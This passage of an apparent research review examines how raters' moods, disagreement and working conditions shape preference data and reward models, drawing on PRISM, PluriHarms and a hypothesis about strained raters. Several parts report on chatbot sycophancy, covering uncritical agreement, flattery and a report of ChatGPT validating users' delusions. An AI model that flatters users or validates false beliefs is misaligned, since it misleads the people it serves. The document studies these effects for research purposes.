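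Independent raters can favour agreement for reasons that have little to do with pride or comfort. Sharma and colleagues wrote requests in which the user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then showed crowdworkers one response that agreed persuasively and another that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers did not necessarily believe the misconception themselves, and they could not look anything up. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Their mistakes seem to come more from failing to spot a false argument than from wanting validation.

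*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) studied outsiders more directly. In two samples of nearly 300 people each, participants read a stranger's conversation with a chatbot and rated both the chatbot's behaviour and the quality of its information. Those who thought the chatbot agreed uncritically did not rate its information significantly higher or lower (correlations of −0.08 and 0). Those who saw it as flattering and eager to please rated the information lower (−0.27 and −0.33), while those who saw it as enthusiastic rated the information higher (0.26 in both samples).

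Outsiders may therefore be harder to win over with flattery than users, though they may still reward enthusiasm. But these are correlations between ratings by the same person, so readers' opinions of a response could instead influence how they describe its compliments. A reader may call the same compliments enthusiasm if they already think the response is good and flattery if they think it is poor.

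## Rater inconsistency and disagreement in PRISM and PluriHarms

The experiments on validation changed what people read. Researchers can also study how much one person's judgments vary, or how much different people disagree about the same text. This requires many judgments per person and a record of who made each one, which the public datasets PRISM and PluriHarms both provide. Neither dataset recorded raters' moods, so emotion is only one possible explanation for the variation in them.

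PRISM dates from late 2023. Crowdworkers in 35 countries filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI, then each had up to seven conversations. Up to four chatbots answered the person's first message, and the person scored each answer on a slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect). *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) explains that the slider hid the number so that it would not anchor their judgment.

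In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Raters saw only the requests, not any responses, and the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. On this scale, a rater whose bad mood raised every harm score would directly raise the averages.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

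The PRISM survey asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI's responses be factual, helpful, well written, safe and creative, cover several viewpoints, and reflect the person's own values. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 responses.

They built a rough text measure for each of the seven attributes. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words. For safety, they counted cautious phrases such as advice to seek professional help. They also measured five features that the survey had not mentioned: length, lists and headings, refusal language, positive sentiment, and phrases of praise or validation. Refusal language included disclaimers such as "as an AI". They then estimated a weight β for each feature x:

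rating = conversation average + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + chatbot effect + position effect + error

The first term absorbs anything that moves every score in a conversation, including a mood that affects them all equally. Each weight is the change in rating, in points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. The table shows eight of the twelve weights.

| Feature | Corresponds to a survey question? | Change in rating |
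|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusal language | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | No | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | No | +0.09 |
| Cautious phrases | Yes | +0.05 |

Features the survey didn't ask about explained at least as much of the variation in scores within conversations as text measures of the attributes it did ask about. The chatbot and the position of the answer together explained 19.5% of this variation. Adding the seven measures of surveyed attributes raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1%.

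Positive sentiment and validation phrases had almost no average effect. The standard errors that Chen, Zheng and Zhu report for other features are mostly between 0.16 and 0.31, so these two weights are probably indistinguishable from zero. This fits the Chatbot Arena analysis, in which the apparent advantage of cheerful answers mostly disappeared after adjustment. But both measures are crude. The sentiment tool applies fixed rules to words, and the validation measure relies on a list of phrases that includes "great question" and "absolutely". That list would miss a response that simply told a user they were right to skip a friend's wedding.

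An average near zero could also result from strong reactions in opposite directions cancelling out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated how much each weight varied between people and between conversations held by the same person. They found that the weight on positive sentiment did not vary significantly between people, but its standard deviation between conversations was equivalent to about 3.4 rating points, many times its average of 0.19.

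A changing mood would produce this pattern if someone welcomed cheerful wording one day and found it grating the next. A change of subject would too, because people may like cheerfulness in an answer about holidays and dislike it in one about abortion. Chen, Zheng and Zhu do not report a significance test for the variation between conversations, and each conversation supplied at most four first-turn answers. Still, researchers who record mood could check whether a rater's liking for cheerful wording changes with it.

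### What people's reasons revealed

Stated priorities did not predict which text features people rewarded. Participants who cared more about an attribute gave its text measure only 0.09 points more weight on average, with a standard error of 0.08. People may not know what they reward, or the text measures may have been poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a response was.

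Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore tried a different measure, based on how other participants had perceived each chatbot. People who prioritised factuality tended to score a chatbot higher if others had found it factual. Across the seven attributes, the average effect was 0.93 points. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the effect disappeared (−0.06). Priorities thus had some connection to ratings, but through people's impressions of the responses.

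After each conversation, participants also rated their top-scoring first answer on the seven attributes and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice. Their reasons closely followed their perceptions, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between their reasons and the text measure of the same attribute was only 0.03, and the association with length was 0.05. Someone who said they chose an answer because it was factual had usually found it factual, but little could be learned from their reason about what had given them that impression.

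Length may have contributed, since people tended to see longer responses as more factual. A likeable tone could create the same impression through the halo effect. The list of reasons also did not include "it made me feel better", so even participants who noticed that a response had this effect could not report it. Because people reported their perceptions and reasons together, after choosing, they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

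Participants' comments about specific features were more informative than their abstract priorities. In their written feedback, some participants asked for shorter answers and others for longer ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, which their abstract priorities did not predict. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did not test whether comments about warmth would be as informative.

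### Four kinds of response

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion only when asked. The table shows the four kinds of response they distinguish, with examples of a PRISM participant giving the same answer different scores.

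| Kind | What the rater does | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Gives a score without having a preference | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or misreads the response | A chatbot repeating the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
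| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, though it may still be unsettled | A chatbot agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. A rater should give similar scores when an item is repeated at a different time, when the request is reworded, and when the responses are reordered. They should also take a coherent position across different items that involve the same value. Instability over time suggests a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and sensitivity to order suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.

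The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave an identical response from the same chatbot two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and one case as a genuine but unsettled preference. These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't measure how common each kind is overall. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

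Mood could explain some of the cases labelled non-attitudes. A polite reply to "Hello" gives a rater little to judge, so a background mood can easily influence the score. The person who scored it 10 may have been in a bad mood, slipped with the slider, or seen the reply beside a better one. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Consistency tests can also miss stable differences in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass a consistency test if they apply their own definition every time.

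The researchers also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This probably overstates their inconsistency. In a robustness check covering about 44,000 similar pairs, 55% conflicted. Pairing the rival answers within every PRISM conversation would produce roughly as many pairs. If most of the pairs came from within conversations, many of the apparent conflicts are just people scoring different answers differently, as PRISM asked them to. In a narrower set of 683 pairs, 20% conflicted.

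PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests that meant the same thing in different words and found three pairs. Raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

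The difference in wording between the two reactor requests seems to have affected the whole group, not just a few erratic raters. The first version averaged 80 and the second 65. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first may sound more alarming. If so, the feeling it evoked still affected the average across about 90 people. But raters may have had a sensible reason to treat the requests differently, since the second could come from someone trying to generate more electricity.

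### Whom a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that discarding inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points.

They did not identify these raters by repeating items. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

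inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

A low ratio means the rater scored requests on one theme more similarly than requests chosen at random. But Li and colleagues built PluriHarms from requests that range from innocent to clearly dangerous, so a careful rater should give very different scores within a theme.

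Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. One rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while another scores them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The variances are 800 and 50. If random sets of five requests have an average variance of 1,000 for both raters, the ratios of theme variance to random-set variance are 0.8 and 0.05. The first rater looks far less consistent, although both put the requests in the same order and neither contradicted themselves. The second rater's scores vary less partly because their average is much higher, and scores near the top of the scale have little room to spread out.

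This may partly explain why raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (r = −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that unstable judgments bias labels towards permissiveness. It could also mean that the filter removes people who sincerely consider fewer requests harmful, or who draw finer distinctions between them.

The 13-point figure is the difference between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, 28 of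 150. Drawing from a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts on borderline requests, but the paper does not report how many.

It is hard to say how many sincere minority views the filter would remove. Li and colleagues found that raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency, which suggests that their filter does not single out a particular demographic group. But in Li and colleagues' main analysis of rater traits, those traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, so the filter could remove many people with permissive views while leaving the demographic mix almost unchanged.

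The filter would not reliably remove emotional judgments either. Someone who recoils from any mention of self-harm and scores every such request 95 would look more consistent than someone who calmly separates requests for safety information from requests for encouragement. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering on their measure would improve a reward model.

### Why agreement scores cannot identify emotion

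Developers more often check how well raters agree with one another. Very different causes can produce the same agreement score, so a low score is not enough to show that the labelling was emotional or careless.

Suppose raters compare warm responses with blunt ones, and the warm response appears on the left half the time. Raters choose the warm response 90% of the time when they are lonely and 10% of the time when they are irritable. Each rater is equally likely to be in either mood, independently of the others. Two raters in the same mood both choose the warm response or both choose the blunt one 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two raters in different moods agree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The table compares these raters with raters who toss a coin.

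| | Moods drive choices | Coin tosses drive choices |
|---|---|---|
| Warm response chosen when lonely | 90% | 50% |
| Warm response chosen when irritable | 10% | 50% |
| Agreement between raters in the same mood | 82% | 50% |
| Agreement between raters in different moods | 18% | 50% |
| Agreement overall | 50% | 50% |
| Kappa overall | 0 | 0 |

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero in both cases, even though mood strongly predicts the labels in the first and is unrelated to them in the second. In the first case, a developer who had recorded moods could calculate kappa separately for each mood and get 0.64, but without that record would see only noise. Asking the same people again later would not help, because their moods would have changed and they would give the same labels only half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues' test of stability over time would suggest that these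 raters had no preferences.

If 70% of the judgments come from lonely raters instead of 50%, the warm response wins 66% of the time and kappa rises to 0.10. If all the raters are lonely, it wins 90% of the time and kappa reaches 0.64. Agreement therefore rises as the bias gets worse, and the same would happen with any condition that pushed a whole workforce's judgments in the same direction, such as the rater strain that concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk.

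Real ratings can also show strong patterns even when raters barely agree. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of eight AI systems on 290 items from a test of emotional text generation. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure for which zero means chance-level agreement, was 0.014. But each rater consistently favoured particular systems, and these preferences differed between raters by far more than chance would explain (F = 31.8). Nobody established whether emotion, taste or different ideas of good writing caused these differences.

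*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that people who label the emotions in a text can disagree because a sentence has several meanings, because its meaning is vague, or because the labellers divide up emotions differently. These causes can produce similar patterns of labels, so researchers need to keep each person's labels to investigate the cause.

### What simulated raters can establish

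*It's Up to Interpretation*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same conclusion about agreement by using language models to simulate raters in different emotional states. The states led to different preferences, but combining the labels hid these differences. Standard measures of agreement could not distinguish them from random noise.

Simulation suits this question because the researcher chooses the rater's state and therefore knows what the agreement measure should detect. One clear failure is enough to show that the measure is unreliable. Researchers could test proposed methods for detecting mood effects the same way before spending money on human raters.

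Simulated raters can't show how much mood changes people's choices, because a model told to act sad may reproduce what people write about sadness instead of what sad people do. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) found that language models responded to people's lasting traits but largely not to their momentary states. This is compatible with the ICML result because the tasks were different. A model can follow an instruction to play a sad rater and still fail to detect that a user is sad.

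Models may also exaggerate how readily people's emotions follow what they read. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared real and simulated users who exchanged text with an AI. The simulated users' writing matched the AI's emotional tone more closely than the real users' writing did. If simulated raters are also more easily influenced by what they read, studies that use them will overstate how much evoked emotion affects labels.

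### Indifference and conflict

Even a single rater's label can conceal whether the rater was indifferent or conflicted. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes a rater with several priorities, each of which may favour a different option. The rater is indifferent if none of the priorities gives much reason to choose either option, and conflicted if strong priorities point in opposite directions. For example, most people would be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but torn if the choice were between their mother and a thousand strangers.

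A forced choice records only one option, whether the rater has equally strong reasons for each or no reasons at all. Flanigan and Si prove that models such as Bradley-Terry are a special case of their own model, in which all the reasons are reduced to a single difference in score and indecision is treated as random noise. Such models therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

The earlier baking example shows how this could apply to felt appeal. Suppose that accuracy adds 3 points in favor of response A for a rater, and warmth adds 3 points in favor of response B. The difference is zero, so Bradley-Terry predicts a 50% chance that the rater chooses A. The prediction is the same for two blunt, correct answers that differ only in punctuation. Now suppose that a lonely mood makes warmth count for 20% more. The chance of choosing A in the baking pair falls to sigmoid(3 − 3.6), or 35%, while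 the other pair stays at 50%. Mood can affect the label more when the rater is torn between strong reasons, but we can't identify those pairs from labels given in a neutral mood.

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when people settle such conflicts in ways the learning system does not expect, for instance by always following one priority. By some measures the system learned their preferences much less accurately, and by others only slightly less. Letting people say they could not decide considerably reduced the number of comparisons needed. This helped even when a single "undecided" option covered both indifference and conflict.

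The argument applies less directly to raters than to people facing moral dilemmas. Flanigan and Si assume that each priority has a legitimate claim on the decision. A rater who finds response B charming but knows its arithmetic is wrong may not feel torn, because the instructions are to put accuracy first. Conflict is more likely when the only instruction is to pick the "better" response and the rater isn't sure whether comfort should count. A tie button would spare the rater a forced choice, but without a follow-up question, the developer still couldn't tell whether the rater saw no difference or liked one response and trusted the other.

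## The hypothesis that strained raters shift reward models

An emotional state that many raters share for months might affect a large dataset, though one rater's bad afternoon hardly will. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who rate responses under sustained distress come to prefer those that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally, and that reward models then learn this preference. Their 2026 paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. It contains no data from preference raters, and they do not claim that the process has affected any particular chatbot.

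They call the favoured style "survival level emotional authenticity". Suppose a user writes that they have barely slept since their father died. A response in this style would acknowledge the grief in its first sentence, affirm it with no "but" or "if", repeat the user's emotional words, and discuss the feeling at length before suggesting anything practical. A more reserved response would express sympathy and then suggest a bereavement counsellor.

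Raters could become distressed in two ways. Some may have spent weeks labelling violent or abusive text for a safety filter before their employer moved them to preference work. Others may meet distressing material in the preference work itself, when users write about suicide or abuse. *Locating Risk* (2025) gives a similar example, a composite scenario in which a crowdworker comes across upsetting content without warning during a task for building mental health AI. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distress from earlier work to change a rater's choices after a reassignment, and distress from the prompts to change them during a session, as sensitive prompts become more frequent.

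### From shifted labels to a shifted chatbot

Let p be the probability that raters in their ordinary state prefer the comforting response to the reserved one. Strained raters prefer it with probability p + δ. If they produce a share f of the labels, the average probability is

(1 − f)p + f(p + δ) = p + fδ

With p = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the shift fδ is 0.03, so the comforting response wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%.

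Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these choices exactly sets the gap between the two scores to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap is zero at 50% and rises to ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, at 53%. The same three-point increase would widen the gap more if raters already had a strong preference. Going from 90% to 93% widens it by 0.39.

The last step is to train the chatbot against these scores, with a penalty λ (Lambert's β) for departing from the starting model. In the ideal solution described earlier, an extra 0.12 of reward multiplies the odds of the comforting response over the reserved one by exp(0.12/λ). The table gives the result for two values of λ, with p at 0.50 throughout. The lower two rows use the paper's values for f and δ, and the top row assumes that distress changes choices much less.

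| Share of labels, f | Shift in those labels, δ | Average shift, fδ | Added reward gap | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.5 | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.120 | 1.27 | 3.32 |

In the case shown in the bottom row, a chatbot that would otherwise give the two responses equally often would give the comforting one 56% of the time when λ is 0.5 and 77% when λ is 0.1.

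These figures depend on the scale of the rewards as well as on λ. If a developer doubles every reward and also doubles λ, the ideal policy stays the same. If the developer doubles only the rewards, the multiplier of 3.32 becomes 11. Bradley-Terry fitting sets an initial scale, but developers can rescale rewards before they train the chatbot. Readers can therefore infer little about the size of the effect from λ unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

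A small λ magnifies differences in quality too. With λ at 0.1, scoring one point higher for good reasons multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, so a bias of 0.12 toward the worse response would almost never change which one the model produces. The bias would matter mostly when the reward model scores two responses nearly the same, as it might with two sympathetic replies that differ only in how soon they suggest getting help.

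Limited evidence suggests that the traits of a group of raters can affect a model. The LessWrong post *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* reports that models trained on preferences from different cohorts differed subtly in style, even on neutral prompts. This supports the idea that a group's labels can affect a model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence about whether distress changes the labels.

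Ordinary checks on a reward model would probably miss the problem. Developers usually test whether the model predicts labels it has not seen. If those labels come from the same strained workforce, learning the workforce's bias will raise the model's score.

### What correlation between raters changes

Raters who work for the same vendor may share managers, schedules and upsetting prompts, so their states may rise and fall together. To show what this does to the data, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the design effect, a formula from survey sampling. For clusters of equal size, with one label per rater, it is

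D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two raters in the same cluster. With 200 raters per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. Dividing 1,000 raters by 20.9 gives about 48, so the whole workforce provides about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The correlation does not change the mean shift, but it makes the estimate less precise. The expected average of a set of labels depends only on the probability behind each label, and these probabilities still average p + fδ however correlated the labels are. For an evenly matched pair, 1,000 independent labels give a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and 48 give one of about 14. A developer might barely detect a three-point shift with 1,000 independent labels but could not with 48.

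Correlation between raters could also do harm that the mean shift does not capture. Suppose a thousand raters work in five workplaces of 200, and distress shifts some workplaces towards comforting responses and others away from them, with an average effect of zero over all possible workplaces. In a sample of only five, these effects would often fail to cancel. The share of votes for the comforting response would typically miss its true value by about 7 points, compared with 1.6 points for independent raters. Because the developer trains on this sample, chance differences in distress between vendors could affect the reward model much as a systematic preference would. Spreading the work over more workplaces would reduce the error, but buying more labels from the same five would hardly help.

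Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters. Even a high correlation would not indicate distress, because raters who follow the same written guide will also make similar choices.

### Evidence on working conditions

Most of the evidence the paper cites comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Perrigo (2023) uncovered the best-known case, at the outsourcing company Sama, in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Workers said they read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day, while Sama said it expected about 70 per shift, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*. But the workers were flagging toxic text so that OpenAI could train a filter, which is a different job from choosing between chatbot responses.

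Vendors move workers between jobs. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* describes a Sama worker named Mathenge who labelled images for self-driving cars until the project ended and Sama transferred him to OpenAI's disturbing texts. For distress to carry over into preference data, a worker would also have to move from such texts to ranking responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that public sources do not show this happening.

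Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a 2025 survey by the labour rights group Equidem. The 76 workers surveyed in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety, depression and irritability.

More recent reporting covers work closer to preference rating. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. Some prompts contain sensitive personal information, and many people use ChatGPT as a therapist or friend, so these contractors could plausibly encounter a lot of distress. But they choose their tasks from a dashboard and have written instructions to escalate any that raise potential safety concerns. Both practices could keep the most distressing material away from the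 contractors it would affect most.

The American union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025, including AI trainers, chatbot evaluators and people who rate search results. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances. Median pay was $15 an hour, and 63% often worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Of the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. One contractor on Google projects described queues of material about suicide and child sexual abuse, with no debriefing.

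The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026) describes a different kind of strain in a worker who goes by Katya. She worked for Mercor, which hires professionals to produce AI training data. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and then cancelled it, while she was saving for a rental deposit. She accepted the next one at 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. She rated chatbot conversations, including whether the tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be practising English, so she was judging calm material while anxious.

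Working conditions vary widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that expert trainers can earn $150 an hour or more, though their work is also insecure. Scale AI says it always warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop whenever they choose, and provides an anonymous support line, according to an article reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP* (2025).

Some strained raters may not affect a reward model. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that raters on Google's AI products complained of pressure to work faster, even on topics such as chemotherapy. Google replied that its quality raters help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

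Together, the reports make it likely that many people who rate chatbots work under strain. They contain more evidence of low pay, deadlines and insecurity than of distressing prompts, and these two kinds of strain may affect labels differently. A rater with five minutes to judge a long answer has an incentive to rely on its length or a first impression, regardless of the answer's emotional content.

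### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with a simpler one, that training makes a chatbot warmer and more agreeable in general. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| | Strained raters | General warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure | Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Raters' preferences stay stable |
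| 2. Kind of prompt | The style is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral ones | Warmth rises about equally everywhere |
| 3. Differences between models | Models with different rater populations differ most on trauma prompts and least on neutral ones | No separate prediction |
| 4. Redirection | Responses to distress validate much more than they suggest help or next steps | The two are in balance |
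| 5. Borderline safety prompts | The chatbot offers support, for example when a user mentions suicidal thoughts | The chatbot refuses more often, in formulaic language |

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no developer of an open model had released fully open human preference data together with its collection methods as of 2026.

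A company could look for the effect without asking raters how they feel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating exposure from the share of sensitive prompts a rater has recently seen, and using timestamps to reconstruct sessions and breaks. The hypothesis would be stronger if labels drifted with exposure, and weaker if they stayed stable once the analysis accounted for prompt topics, chatbot version and changes to the instructions. Drift alone would not be enough evidence, because habit can also change labels, as it may have in the Setswana tweet project that Abdulmumin and colleagues described.

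### Measuring the style

The researchers propose testing the other predictions by measuring what chatbots write. Their plan uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts or tasks, and borderline safety cases. Each chatbot would answer every prompt at least five times, both with and without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer).

Some measures count words, such as validating phrases with no "if" or "but" nearby, hedges, and references to therapy or coping strategies. Others compare the emotional vocabulary of the prompt and the response, or record how far into the response the first validation comes. A classifier would also sort each sentence into validation (V), questions (Q) or redirection towards help and solutions (R), which gives two ratios:

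validation to questions = (V + 1) / (Q + 1)

validation to redirection = (V + 1) / (R + 1)

Suppose a chatbot tells a bereaved user, "That is heartbreaking. Of course you can't concentrate. What was she like? A bereavement group might help." The reply has two validating sentences, one question and one redirection, so both ratios are 1.5. Without the question and the redirection, both would be 3. A reply of five validating sentences and nothing else would score 6, although it is no more one-sided than a reply of only two, so researchers would need to allow for length.

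The plan also calls for comparing chatbot replies with human replies to similar prompts from online peer support groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that replies in these groups often validate a lot and redirect little, which could make a very validating chatbot look normal. They recommend adding replies that follow clinical norms. But even clinicians may not provide a firm standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate AI responses on mental health with a shared scoring guide, and their reliability was only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 would be perfect. If experts disagree this much about what a good reply is, it will be hard to show that a strained rater chose the wrong one.

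### The pilot on Tulu 3

The planned pilot would test the measures on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. The first version was trained only to imitate example answers. The second also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. The third was then trained further on tasks with checkable answers. Each version would respond five times to each of 200 prompts, for a total of 3,000 responses.

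The researchers would first check whether the measures are reliable, for instance by requiring a kappa above 0.6 between the automatic classifications and independent reference labels. They would then check whether early validation and emotional mirroring occur together with few hedges and little clinical language, as predicted. Finally, they would test whether the style is stronger on distress prompts than on neutral ones, and whether that difference changes between versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

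Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not reported results from the pilot, and nobody else appears to have published any. Even a clear success would not show that strained raters influenced Tulu 3, because OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons for Tulu 3's preference training and wrote some of the model's example answers. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the pilot as a test of the instrument.

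The example answers could also hide an effect. Yang and colleagues found that open models had most of their sycophancy before preference training. If Tulu 3 learned a validating style from GPT-4o's answers, preference training might add little, and the comparison between versions would show almost no change.

### Would distress create a taste for validation?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the values of f and δ are invented. A δ of 0.15 would be a large effect, since distress would change a 50–50 split between choices to 65–35. By comparison, the replicated effect of mood on life satisfaction is small.

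The direction of the effect is just as uncertain. The researchers explain why distressed raters would want validation by combining attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety, with research on feelings as information. But attachment theory describes people who want comfort for themselves, whereas a rater is reading comfort addressed to a stranger. A rater who has read about abuse all week might be moved by a tender reply, or might be numb and find it cloying.

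Earlier findings give some reason to expect the second reaction. Workers in unpleasant moods did worse with a chatbot in one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, and the outsiders in Rehani and colleagues' samples gave lower ratings to information from chatbots they saw as flattering. In the model, δ can be negative, and raters' strain would then make chatbots colder.

A fairly small experiment could determine the direction of the effect if it is as large as in the paper's example. About 170 independent choices in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 65%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters in neutral conditions and under induced stress, but warn that such studies could retraumatise people and would need ethical review.

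A gentler option is to use existing variation. If a vendor already assigns sensitive batches at random, it could hide the same few control pairs before and after them and check whether raters' choices change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats in a study where two people labelled items from research papers as annoying or not. Of 80 repeats, one person gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67. One person's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch but jumped between two batches labelled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of papers. Such jumps can happen without traumatic content, so the vendor would also need a comparison group that did neutral work between the two sets of control pairs.

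### Warmth by design

A chatbot may comfort people because its developer wants it to. The OpenAI guide that Cox saw calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters who follow it will reward more warmth in replies to grieving users than in replies about spreadsheets, so the resulting chatbot will fit the second prediction even if its raters were calm.

This shows a weakness in the comparison between the two accounts. The general account depends on warmth rising equally on all prompts, which a sensible developer would never aim for. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the equal rise is an assumption, and that their test on different kinds of prompt cannot by itself identify strain as the cause. The fifth prediction has the same problem, since a company might deliberately train its chatbot to support suicidal users instead of turning them away with a stock reply.

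Commercial incentives can also make a chatbot warmer. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI treated the rate at which users returned as a key measure of success. A spokesperson quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said people return because they find ChatGPT useful. Whatever the reason users return, a company that chooses between versions by return rate may end up with a more comforting one, even if none of its raters preferred it.

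Instructions to raters can also counteract the proposed effect. Cox reports that OpenAI's contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. Raters who are told to penalise flattery may do so even when they are strained. Later rounds of training can also override what earlier raters preferred.

### Transmission through AI judges

According to Lambert's textbook, many new projects use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human preference data. An AI judge does not get tired or upset, but it may have learned in earlier training to favor responses that validate the user, and it would then pass that preference on through its labels.

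In the model, this is the case where f equals 1, because a single judge produces every label. A judge that leaned towards validation by three points would shift the average as much as a fifth of human raters leaning by fifteen. Adding labels from the same judge would not dilute the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that a preference could pass from model to model long after the original raters had left, which would make its source very hard to trace.

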